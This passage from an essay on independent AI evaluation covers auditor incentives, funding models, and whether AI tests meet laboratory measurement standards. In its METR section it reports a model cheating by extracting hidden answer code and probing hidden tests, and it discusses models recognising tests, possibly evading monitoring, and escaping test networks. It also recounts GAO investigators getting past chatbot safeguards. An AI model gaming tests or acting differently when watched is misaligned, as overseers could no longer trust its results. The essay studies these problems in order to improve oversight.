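Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the reformed system, so better auditors joining the reform can't explain the change. This may be the most important result for anyone designing a registry, because the regulator had certified all these firms and their honesty still depended on who hired and checked them.

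About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished plants, which made a truthful report much riskier for the worst polluters. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases in which a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of those above ten times the limit.

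The size of the average reduction is less certain. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the most extreme values lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings were real.

#### Which parts worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, payment from the pool, the higher fee and the backchecks, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them as a package. They had too few plants to test each part alone.

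They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but never checked could keep the extra money instead of spending it on measurements. If the plant still chose its auditor, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with backchecks. An auditor assigned at random but paid less than the measurements cost would have a reason to invent them. This is plausible, though the experiment didn't test it.

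The accuracy bonus began a year later, so some separate evidence exists on its effect. The pollution levels in auditors' reports jumped at plants in the reformed system just as the bonus started, but not at the others. However, something else could have changed at the same time.

The central pool held money raised for the study, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the tested companies financed the pool themselves, as many proposals for AI would require. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers could eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

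### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone gel. Roughly 300,000 women around the world received PIP implants before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010. A French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013.

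EU law required a notified body to approve the manufacturer's quality system and examine the implant's design. Manufacturers could choose and pay their own notified body. PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland, which visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial silicone. The plants in Gujarat, by contrast, got no warning of backchecks.

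A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have seen that the company wasn't using the approved gel. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all necessary steps to fulfil their obligations. The court also ruled that national law determines when a notified body must compensate patients.

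Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because it saw no such evidence in her case. In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it did what the law required and that PIP deceived it.

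These rulings concern the notified body's duties and don't establish that the fees made TÜV Rheinland lenient. But a company that chooses its assessor has little reason to pick one that does more than the law demands. The EU therefore changed the law with its 2017 medical device regulation, which requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. For the riskiest devices, including breast implants, assessors must also check, where appropriate, that the materials a manufacturer bought match the number of devices it made, which is essentially the check Schmitt had said would expose the fraud.

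### Credit ratings before 2008

People who write about AI policy often compare AI evaluators to the agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers paid for the ratings and could shop for the one they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, said AI audits could repeat this mistake, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

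Research that Duflo and colleagues cite supports this account of credit ratings. One study compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by bond sellers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by sellers probably had more business at stake.

AI evaluators may be in a worse position than rating agencies were in two respects. Rating agencies had many clients, while only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so an evaluator that loses one of them loses a large part of its possible work. Bond sellers also often needed a rating to reach investors, whereas an AI developer that doesn't like the available evaluators can go without an evaluation where no law requires one.

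### Pressure on AI evaluators

At a California Senate hearing in autumn 2026, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers so that developers would keep working with them, CalMatters reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that she had heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She asked what they were holding back as a result.

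Neither of them gave an example of a finding that an evaluator had softened or left out. Such cases would be hard to find, since an evaluator who softens a report has no reason to say so. But both described a fear of losing future access and work, which a rule about fees alone would not remove. According to Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, several frontier AI companies have voluntarily given outsiders access to models before release. Because this access is voluntary, the companies can end it.

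The developer can also influence the result by choosing what access to give the evaluator. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, fathomai points out that this access shapes the evaluator's whole method. An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model has to work differently from one who can read the model's internal reasoning or turn off its safeguards. The evaluator limited to questions could report honestly on everything it saw and still miss the main problem.

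Bauer-Kahan also worries that developers may treat testing as a performance to reassure the public, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, sees a risk in legal requirements too, because organisations that test only to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, which he co-wrote for the center, cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools that appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

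The evidence from Gujarat supports part of both arguments. The law there required audits for more than a decade, and the plants mostly bought cheap, unreliable ones. The reform kept the requirement but changed who chose, paid and checked the auditor, and reports became much more accurate. A legal requirement therefore seems compatible with honest audits, but it can't produce them on its own.

### The evaluators' letter

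After the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, evaluators and researchers published their own conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, dated 18 September 2026. The document lists more than 100 signatories. Jefferson Public Radio later reported over 200, including a former OpenAI whistleblower.

The letter calls on all frontier AI companies to embed evaluators to examine their models, serious incidents, and training and safety practices. It asks that evaluators have full editorial control, so that a developer can't rewrite or suppress their conclusions. Evaluators should disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own, govern, or do other significant business with the organisations that evaluate them. No payment or reward may depend on what the evaluators find.

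The signatories also want each developer to embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and to let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the developer's staff. The organisations should be open about their methods, their findings and the access they received. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the signatories suggested giving all the evaluators the same access as the developer's own safety employees.

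These conditions would address some pressures better than others. Editorial control protects a finding once the evaluator has decided to report it. Using several evaluators makes leniency riskier, because an evaluator that reports no problems may have to explain why two others found some. But a developer could meet the condition on payment by paying a flat fee, whatever the findings, and still decline to renew the contract after a critical report.

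Embedding gives evaluators far better access than they would have from outside, but they also spend months working beside the people whose decisions they judge. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. The Gujarat results are more hopeful, since auditors there changed their behaviour when their incentives changed. However, those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant.

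### Repeating an evaluator's work

In Gujarat, the colleges could check an auditor by taking another sample from the same chimney. To check an AI evaluation this way, a second evaluator would need the same version of the model, a comparable harness and the same access. The second evaluator would also have to repeat the test many times, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

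Evaluations can also be expensive to repeat. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained them to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It then invited outside assessors to review its methods and results, explaining that repeating similar work would have taken a lot of resources. Reviewers can find a badly designed test or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the data. They are less likely to notice that somebody recorded a result wrongly or left it out, which a backcheck might reveal.

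Publishing results is a cheaper check. Siegel-Singh thinks evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of their work. This could work well for ordinary tests, but detailed results on biological weapons or computer attacks could help attackers. A regulator could instead pay a second evaluator to repeat a small random share of those tests in private. In Gujarat, a 20% chance of a backcheck was part of the package that made auditors much more truthful, although nobody knows whether a smaller chance would have been enough.

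### Four ways to pay for AI evaluation

#### Payment by the developer

Having the developer pay for testing is practical because the developer has the money, knows its own model and can hire an evaluator within weeks. It also makes the company that creates the risk pay to examine it. The obvious argument against this arrangement is the experience of Gujarat, where auditors chosen and paid by industrial plants underreported the plants' pollution.

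Defenders of developer-paid testing can answer that evaluators depend on their reputations, because a report from a firm known to pass everyone does little to help a developer reassure the public. Duflo and colleagues partly agree. They expect better incentives in markets with only a few large auditors, and they found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But they add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight, even in very concentrated markets. If developers continue to pay, multi-year contracts would at least make it harder for them to drop an evaluator after one unfavorable report.

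#### A pooled fund

Under a proposal in Tech Policy Press, frontier AI companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, would convene its founding members and provide the initial money. Charitable donations have helped pay for independent assessments so far, but they are unpredictable and insufficient, according to the proposal. Siegel-Singh wants governments to contribute to a pool as well, and Anthropic has endorsed pooling.

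If developers pay evaluators from a shared pool, no single developer can punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. But the developers could still do so together. They all have an interest in lenient evaluations, and an association they control could give the money to lenient evaluators.

The best arrangement is for developers to fund testing without controlling how the money is spent. Public companies, for example, have to pay a fee that finances the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but they don't decide how the Board spends it. AI developers could likewise pay into a fund according to a formula, and people outside the industry could choose the evaluators. If each developer could still pick from the evaluators the fund supports, the fund would do little to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient one.

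#### Assignment by the state

In late 2026, a panel of four experts convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies would no longer hire their own. CalMatters reports that the panel also wants California to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or technical expertise. Legislators could turn these recommendations into bills once they returned to Sacramento on 7 December.

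Assigning auditors to developers is the option closest to the Gujarat reform, but it may not work well for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, and any of them could measure the standard pollutants. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous biological knowledge. A random draw could assign that test to a cybersecurity firm. An official who chose the auditor instead would need to understand the field and could face lobbying from developers and auditors.

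The state could assign evaluators at random from those qualified for each kind of risk. Even if only two were qualified, the developer would lose the power to replace one after a critical report. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings, where an auditor must first spend time and money learning how the client works. The law would also have to require the developer to give access to whichever evaluator the state assigned.

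The panel also suggested adding a surcharge to the fees AI companies pay auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. The panel thus seems to expect companies to keep paying for audits. If the state assigned auditors but let companies negotiate the fees, a company could still press for a cheap, superficial audit, and a surcharge would give it slightly more reason to. In Gujarat, the researchers set the fee in advance at a level that covered the work.

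#### Payment by buyers or insurers

An insurer that covered harm from an AI model would have its own reason to want an honest evaluation, as did the fire insurers who backed Merrill's first laboratory. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that such insurance is difficult today because insurers have no trusted outside way to judge catastrophic risks.

A few insurance companies already support the field. AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI developers, had raised $7.5 million by its launch, according to The Decoder, and one of its funders was the AI Underwriting Company. AVERI has also accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies. Its founder, Miles Brundage, says these employees want more accountability, but some may also own shares in the companies that auditors would examine.

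An insurer cares only about the losses it would have to cover. If its policy pays at most $100 million, a disaster that costs $50 billion is no worse for it than one that costs $100 million. It can also exclude catastrophes from the policy. Buyers can each wait for another buyer to pay for an evaluation and then use the result. A hospital buying an AI system also has more reason to ask whether the system reads scans correctly than whether a stranger could use the same model to attack a power grid.

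Governments could require developers to carry much more insurance, as many countries do for nuclear power stations. Insurers could then refuse to cover a developer that wouldn't let evaluators in, which would give evaluators a way to get access without relying on the developer's goodwill. The first policies would still be hard to price, and insurers might have to pay for evaluations before they had earned any premiums. Their support might also be temporary, as it was for Merrill's laboratory.

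## Whether AI tests meet the requirements of laboratory measurement

The engineering colleges could check Gujarat's auditors because two competent people who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. Evaluators of AI models can't yet expect their results to agree in this way. In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), and neither score was a mistake.

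A testing laboratory also has to define the quantity it measures, validate its method, trace its result to a reference and state the result's uncertainty. Evaluators of AI systems can meet some of these requirements for some tests.

### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

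| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as wide when both use the maximum. Changing the effort setting alone moved the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but barely changed it in the Provider Adapter.

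ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface so that scores are comparable. Its Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

Metallurgists have long measured Rockwell hardness, the depth to which a specified tip sinks into metal under a specified load. It has no meaning apart from that procedure, but laboratories can be accredited to measure it because everyone uses the same tip and load and names the scale in the report. An AI score could work the same way if the harness, its settings and the model version were always part of the result.

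In practice people drop the label. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. OpenAI had already shown in July how much the harness matters, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

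### How METR counts cheating

The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is closer to what outsiders want to know. The time horizon is the length of the tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness.

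METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code into its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
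|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Each way of scoring cheating measures something different. Counting it as failure measures roughly how much work the model will complete by permitted means. That may understate its ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for tasks it may not be able to do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR without data on several of the long tasks that best distinguish strong models, so the interval extends to more than five working years.

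METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. This conclusion may well be right, and ISO/IEC 17025 would let a laboratory include it in a report if the laboratory marked it as an opinion, not as a test result.

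METR also had access to Sol's raw reasoning, which makes cheating easier to spot. An evaluator that saw only the final answers might have missed some cheating and counted more successes under the same rule.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

Benchmark developers can validate a coding benchmark much as a water laboratory validates a method with added lead. They can write several correct solutions and several wrong ones, and check that the benchmark's tests accept only the correct ones.

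SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard measure of how well models write software, had no such check on many of its tasks. Each of its 500 problems came from a real fault in an open-source project. The model had to repair the fault well enough to pass hidden tests originally written for the human programmer's repair. OpenAI had three software engineers review each problem before publishing the set in 2024.

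*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's re-examination of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In one, the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair with any other function name failed. In another, the description covered one fault, but the tests also covered two others.

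The 82 problems make up about 16% of the set. If nobody could solve them honestly, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The true share of flawed problems could be higher, since OpenAI examined only those that o3 often failed and would probably have missed problems whose tests were too lenient.

The answers had also leaked. OpenAI tested models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem text for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of a problem's description and repair from its identification number alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included information recalled from the software's release notes. For such problems, the benchmark partly measures what the developer included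 in the training data.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. By then the highest pass rate was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 of those passes must have been on broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete repairs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

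A safety test can also measure the wrong thing. In an exercise by several government institutes, Canadian researchers found that two models resisted malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages better in Farsi than in English. The researchers think the models were worse at following Farsi instructions of any kind, rather than more careful, and expect them to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

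### When a model recognises a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and fully ran the pollution controls only during that test. Every laboratory that followed the official procedure would have got the same low reading. American researchers uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust on the road.

An AI model can also detect signs that it is being tested, such as invented company names, a conveniently placed password in a file, or a tool that doesn't behave like the real one. If the model then behaves differently, the result doesn't show how it will behave in use. Volkswagen intended its cars to behave differently in tests, but an AI model could learn to do this without its developer intending it, if it was scored higher during training for behaving well in situations that looked like tests.

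A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), Seah, Zheng and colleagues describe a model told to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number. The model complied, called the task an exercise, and advised using such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if it had believed the application was real, in which case the test made it look more dangerous than it is. A model that refuses because it suspects a test would look safer than it is. Seah and colleagues noticed at least seven signs of test awareness in the English tasks, two from one model and five from the other, but didn't count them in the other languages.

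METR also saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment. METR found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour. But METR warns that if later models misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade detection, and that an evaluator without deep access to the developer's systems couldn't tell whether they had.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, running more tasks doesn't correct the results. Agreement among laboratories doesn't help either if the model recognises all their tests. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, read the model's reasoning, and compare its behaviour in tests with records of actual use. Reading the reasoning works only while the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Records of actual use are the nearest equivalent to measuring a car's exhaust on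 the road, but the developer holds most of them.

### References for AI tests

AI evaluators have no equivalent of a water laboratory's reference solution, because nobody sells a model with a certified ability to write software. They mostly compare models with people or with other models.

ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play its games before launch. It measures a model's efficiency on each level against the median number of moves among the people who finished it. A comparison with people is easy to understand, but it depends on which people take part. METR's time horizons similarly depend on how long skilled people need for each task.

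A model whose weights anyone can download makes a more stable reference than one offered only over the internet, which the company can change. Two laboratories with the same files have the same model. A laboratory could rerun an old open model every time it modified its test harness. If the score rose from 41% to 47%, and repeated runs normally differed by less than that, the staff would know that the new harness had changed the measurement. An old model might not reveal every problem, though, because it may be too weak to find a loophole that a frontier model uses to cheat.

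MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades the safety of chat models by comparing them with a reference system. Its *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B an overall grade of "Good". The published boundaries appear to be fixed multiples of the reference system's rate of unsafe answers, with "Good" running from half that rate to one and a half times it. A model can therefore be graded "Good" with 6.3% to 18.8% unsafe answers on defamation, and with 13.8% to 41.4% on child sexual exploitation, presumably because the reference system did worse there. The method gives a repeatable comparison, but a buyer who sees only the word "Good" might not expect such high rates.

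### What the stated uncertainty leaves out

Evaluators often report a margin of error to account for chance in the choice of tasks. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, for instance, the standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156), or about 4 percentage points.

A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. In the cybersecurity part of the institutes' exercise, two models attempted 79 hacking puzzles ten times each. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of the puzzles, and the other did so for 39. A single attempt per puzzle would not have shown this variation. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so evaluators can deal with this source of error with a moderate number of repeated attempts.

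Scoring errors are harder to deal with. Evaluators often have one model judge another's behaviour, because reading thousands of long transcripts would take people too long. In the same exercise, two judge models disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and were usually more lenient. Suppose human reviewers decide that a model behaved safely in 46% of tasks. A judge model that disagrees with them in 23% of tasks, always by being more lenient, would report 69%, and the standard error would still be about 4 points.

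A margin of error that covers only random variation can be misleading, as METR's figures show. Its interval under the standard rule, 5 to 40 hours, includes neither of the results under the other two rules. METR published all three results, so readers can see how much they depend on the rule. An evaluator that published only the first would have met the field's usual expectations for reporting uncertainty.

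### Three laboratories and 200 tasks

Suppose a regulator asks three laboratories to measure how well a model can break into computers. Each runs 200 tasks of the same kind, and they report success rates of 60%, 70% and 80%.

If the model's true success rate were 70%, the standard error from chance would be

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032

or about 3.2 percentage points. The standard deviation of the three reported rates is 10 points, so chance explains little of the disagreement. Subtracting variances, as in the ISO 5725 method for water, gives a between-laboratory standard deviation of

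√(10² − 3.2²) ≈ 9.5 points.

If the laboratories each ran 2,000 tasks, the error from chance would fall to about 1 point, but the expected standard deviation of their results would be √(9.5² + 1²), still slightly over 9.5. Running ten times as many tasks would reduce the disagreement by less than half a point.

Each laboratory's report would look sound on its own. The laboratory that found a 60% success rate would give a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%, and the one that found 80% would give 74% to 86%. If the law required extra safeguards for any model that succeeded in more than 75% of tasks, the developer would need them according to only one of the three laboratories.

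Three laboratories are too few to estimate the 9.5 points precisely. The usual confidence interval runs from about 4 points to far above 9.5. But even 4 points is more than the error from chance, so the regulator should look for the cause before paying for more tasks.

The laboratories could look for the cause of their differing scores by exchanging harnesses. Perhaps the laboratory with the lowest score didn't let the model run its own code, and the one with the highest score counted cheating as success. If all three get about 70% when they use the same harness and scoring rule, they have found most of the cause and can specify both in the method. If they still disagree, they can compare their other settings and then read the transcripts of tasks on which their results differ.

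### The joint testing exercises

Government AI institutes have carried out the closest thing to such a comparison. Their network, founded in 2024, has ten members, including the US, the UK, Singapore, Japan and the EU. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, which covered school mathematics, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in 14 languages. According to NIST, whose parent department housed the American institute, the institutes' experts met weekly and each team recorded its choices, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers. The first two benchmarks were probably already too easy for the model. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise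 from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that the network accepted this because it wanted to learn how to run tests jointly, not to produce new results.

In February 2025 a second exercise tested models' safeguards in several languages and added hacking tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* quotes a finding of the earlier exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". If small changes had a large effect with simple questions and cooperative teams, results will probably differ more between laboratories that test agents (models that use tools over many steps) without consulting one another.

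#### The exercise on agents

Seah and colleagues report the third exercise, which tested agents. In the part on fraud and leaks of private information, Singapore's institute ran the main tests on two anonymous models in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language. Institutes from the other countries translated the tasks and judged the transcripts. On average, one model behaved safely in 46% of tasks and the other in 23%, with one run per language.

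A single institute ran the main tests, so the results can't show how much several institutes would have differed. People also disagreed about the same transcript. Some reviewers thought that sending a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name was a leak, and others didn't. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, humans tended to fail it for partly complying, while some of the judge models passed it. The French and Canadian chapters give different English pass rates for the same model, 60% and 57.1%, perhaps because unscorable cases were treated differently.

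The cybersecurity part was closer to a laboratory comparison. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office agreed on a common baseline, with the same tools, ten attempts per task and the same limit on how much text a model could process. Each then varied different settings. This was an efficient way to learn which settings matter, but measuring reproducibility would have required every institute to repeat the same tests independently.

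Several settings had little effect on the results. Doubling the text limit brought almost no extra successes, and changing the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis. When the institutes removed the tool for running Python programs, the models ran them through another tool. Temperature, the setting for randomness, affected the models differently. On one benchmark, the first model's average score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while the second was much less sensitive, possibly because other settings already limited its randomness. The report's closing summary and UK AISI's shorter account both attribute the decline to the wrong model, an error that a second reader might have caught by checking the text against the results.

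A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle required downloading a file that opened normally in a web browser but couldn't be reached from the test machine, and both models failed all ten attempts. A laboratory with a different network configuration could have reported a higher score for the same models without being any better at testing.

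Seah and colleagues recommend testing settings such as temperature on a few tasks and choosing the best settings for each model. This is sensible if the aim is to measure the best a model can do, which is what matters for dangerous abilities. But the result depends on the laboratory's skill at tuning. An accreditable method would have to specify the tuning too, for example by fixing which settings staff may change and how many hours they may spend tuning them.

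### Where the standards stand

Standards bodies have written more about how to organise AI testing than about how to carry out particular tests. CEN and CENELEC's report on AI conformity assessment, TR 17894, reviews existing methods and their gaps. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, so an accreditation body couldn't use it to decide whether a laboratory performs a test correctly.

The European Commission has also asked the two bodies for harmonised standards. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the EU's AI Act. The request covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but only for systems the law classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. It doesn't cover tests of general-purpose models for dangerous abilities. The standards were due in April 2025, and the first draft, prEN 18286, went out for public comment that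 October. It concerns a company's quality management, which auditors would assess rather than testing laboratories.

ISO and IEC have gone further with ordinary machine learning. Their 2022 specification, TS 4213, explains how to measure the performance of systems that sort things into categories, such as scans with and without a tumour. Their 2025 specification, TS 42119-2, explains how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI. Their joint committee has also been working on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

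The network of government institutes has produced guidance that is closer to what an evaluator needs day to day. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first best-practice document for third-party evaluators, which builds on NIST's AI 800-2. The new document covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings for generating answers, the scoring criteria, and the logs to keep. An accreditation body could turn much of this into requirements. The network plans to cover agents next.

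An international standard commonly takes about three years to write, while the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If a committee standardised a set of tasks, models could probably already solve the tasks or would have memorised the answers by the time the standard was published. The committee would do better to standardise how laboratories write new tasks, check them for faults, keep them secret and retire them.

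### Tests that come closest

The AI tests closest to being accreditable have a narrow purpose and correct answers that can be established independently. A laboratory could run tumour-detection software on scans from patients with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and report how many tumours it missed. It could test transcription software on recordings that two people had transcribed separately. Accredited laboratories already test face and fingerprint recognition in a similar way. These tests still need a representative sample, because software that reads one hospital's scans well may do badly on scans from another hospital's equipment.

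Among tests of general-purpose models, ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness comes fairly close to meeting the requirements of laboratory measurement, because ARC Prize publishes its testing code and policy and labels the conditions. MLCommons has versioned tests and a fixed reference. For either, a laboratory would need to show that its staff can run the method correctly and get about the same result as others. Neither would give a regulator a measure of how dangerous a model is.

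Hacking puzzles are the most promising tests for dangerous abilities. The model has to find a secret string of characters hidden in a practice system, so a program can check the answer and nobody has to judge the transcript. With a fixed harness, working files and fresh puzzles, several laboratories could plausibly agree on a model's success rate. That rate would apply only to puzzles, which have a known solution and no defender trying to stop the attack. A low rate also wouldn't prove that the model is harmless, because it might solve more puzzles with a better harness. A laboratory could be accredited to report that a named version solved 40 of 79 puzzles under stated conditions, but not to certify that the model can't break into a hospital's computers.

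## What a facility that tests advanced AI models needs

To report how many of 79 hacking puzzles a model solved, a laboratory needs access to the model, money for computing, staff who can recognise a broken puzzle, a test network that the model can't leave and a safe place to keep its findings. Unlike a water laboratory, which can buy nearly everything it uses, an AI laboratory depends on the developer for access. Containment is also difficult, and in the summer of 2026 even experienced testers failed to keep models inside the test network.

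### What an ordinary account can reveal

An evaluator who gets no help from the developer can still test a model through an ordinary account. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT this way in spring 2026 without telling the companies. According to MeriTalk (2026), the GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests, but the investigators got past the safeguards on each one and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience, consulted experts, and concluded that the resulting plans were largely viable. The GAO released its report on 18 November.

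A single success proves that something is possible, so the tests support the GAO's main claim, that these products could help someone plan an attack. Another advantage of the tests is that they were unannounced, unlike TÜV Rheinland's visits to PIP.

The GAO's tests can't show which chatbot is safest or how often an attacker would succeed. The GAO tried one scenario per chatbot. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. The GAO agreed with Anthropic, which makes Claude, that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results didn't support comparisons.

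Anthropic also objected that the GAO had not measured how much a chatbot adds to what a user could do without one, as FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports. To measure that, a tester could give one group a chatbot and another only a search engine, then have experts grade the plans without knowing who wrote them. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

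The GAO also couldn't determine whether a safeguard or an error had caused two platforms to remove parts of the chat histories. The developers' own logs might have shown which it was. By the time the report came out, all four companies said they had improved their products. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers, but the GAO did not verify this.

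### What more access adds

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit, each with more access and time than the one below. The table adds an ordinary user account below the lowest level.

| Access | A conclusion it could support | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account | A user got past the safeguards on this version | How often that would happen, and why |
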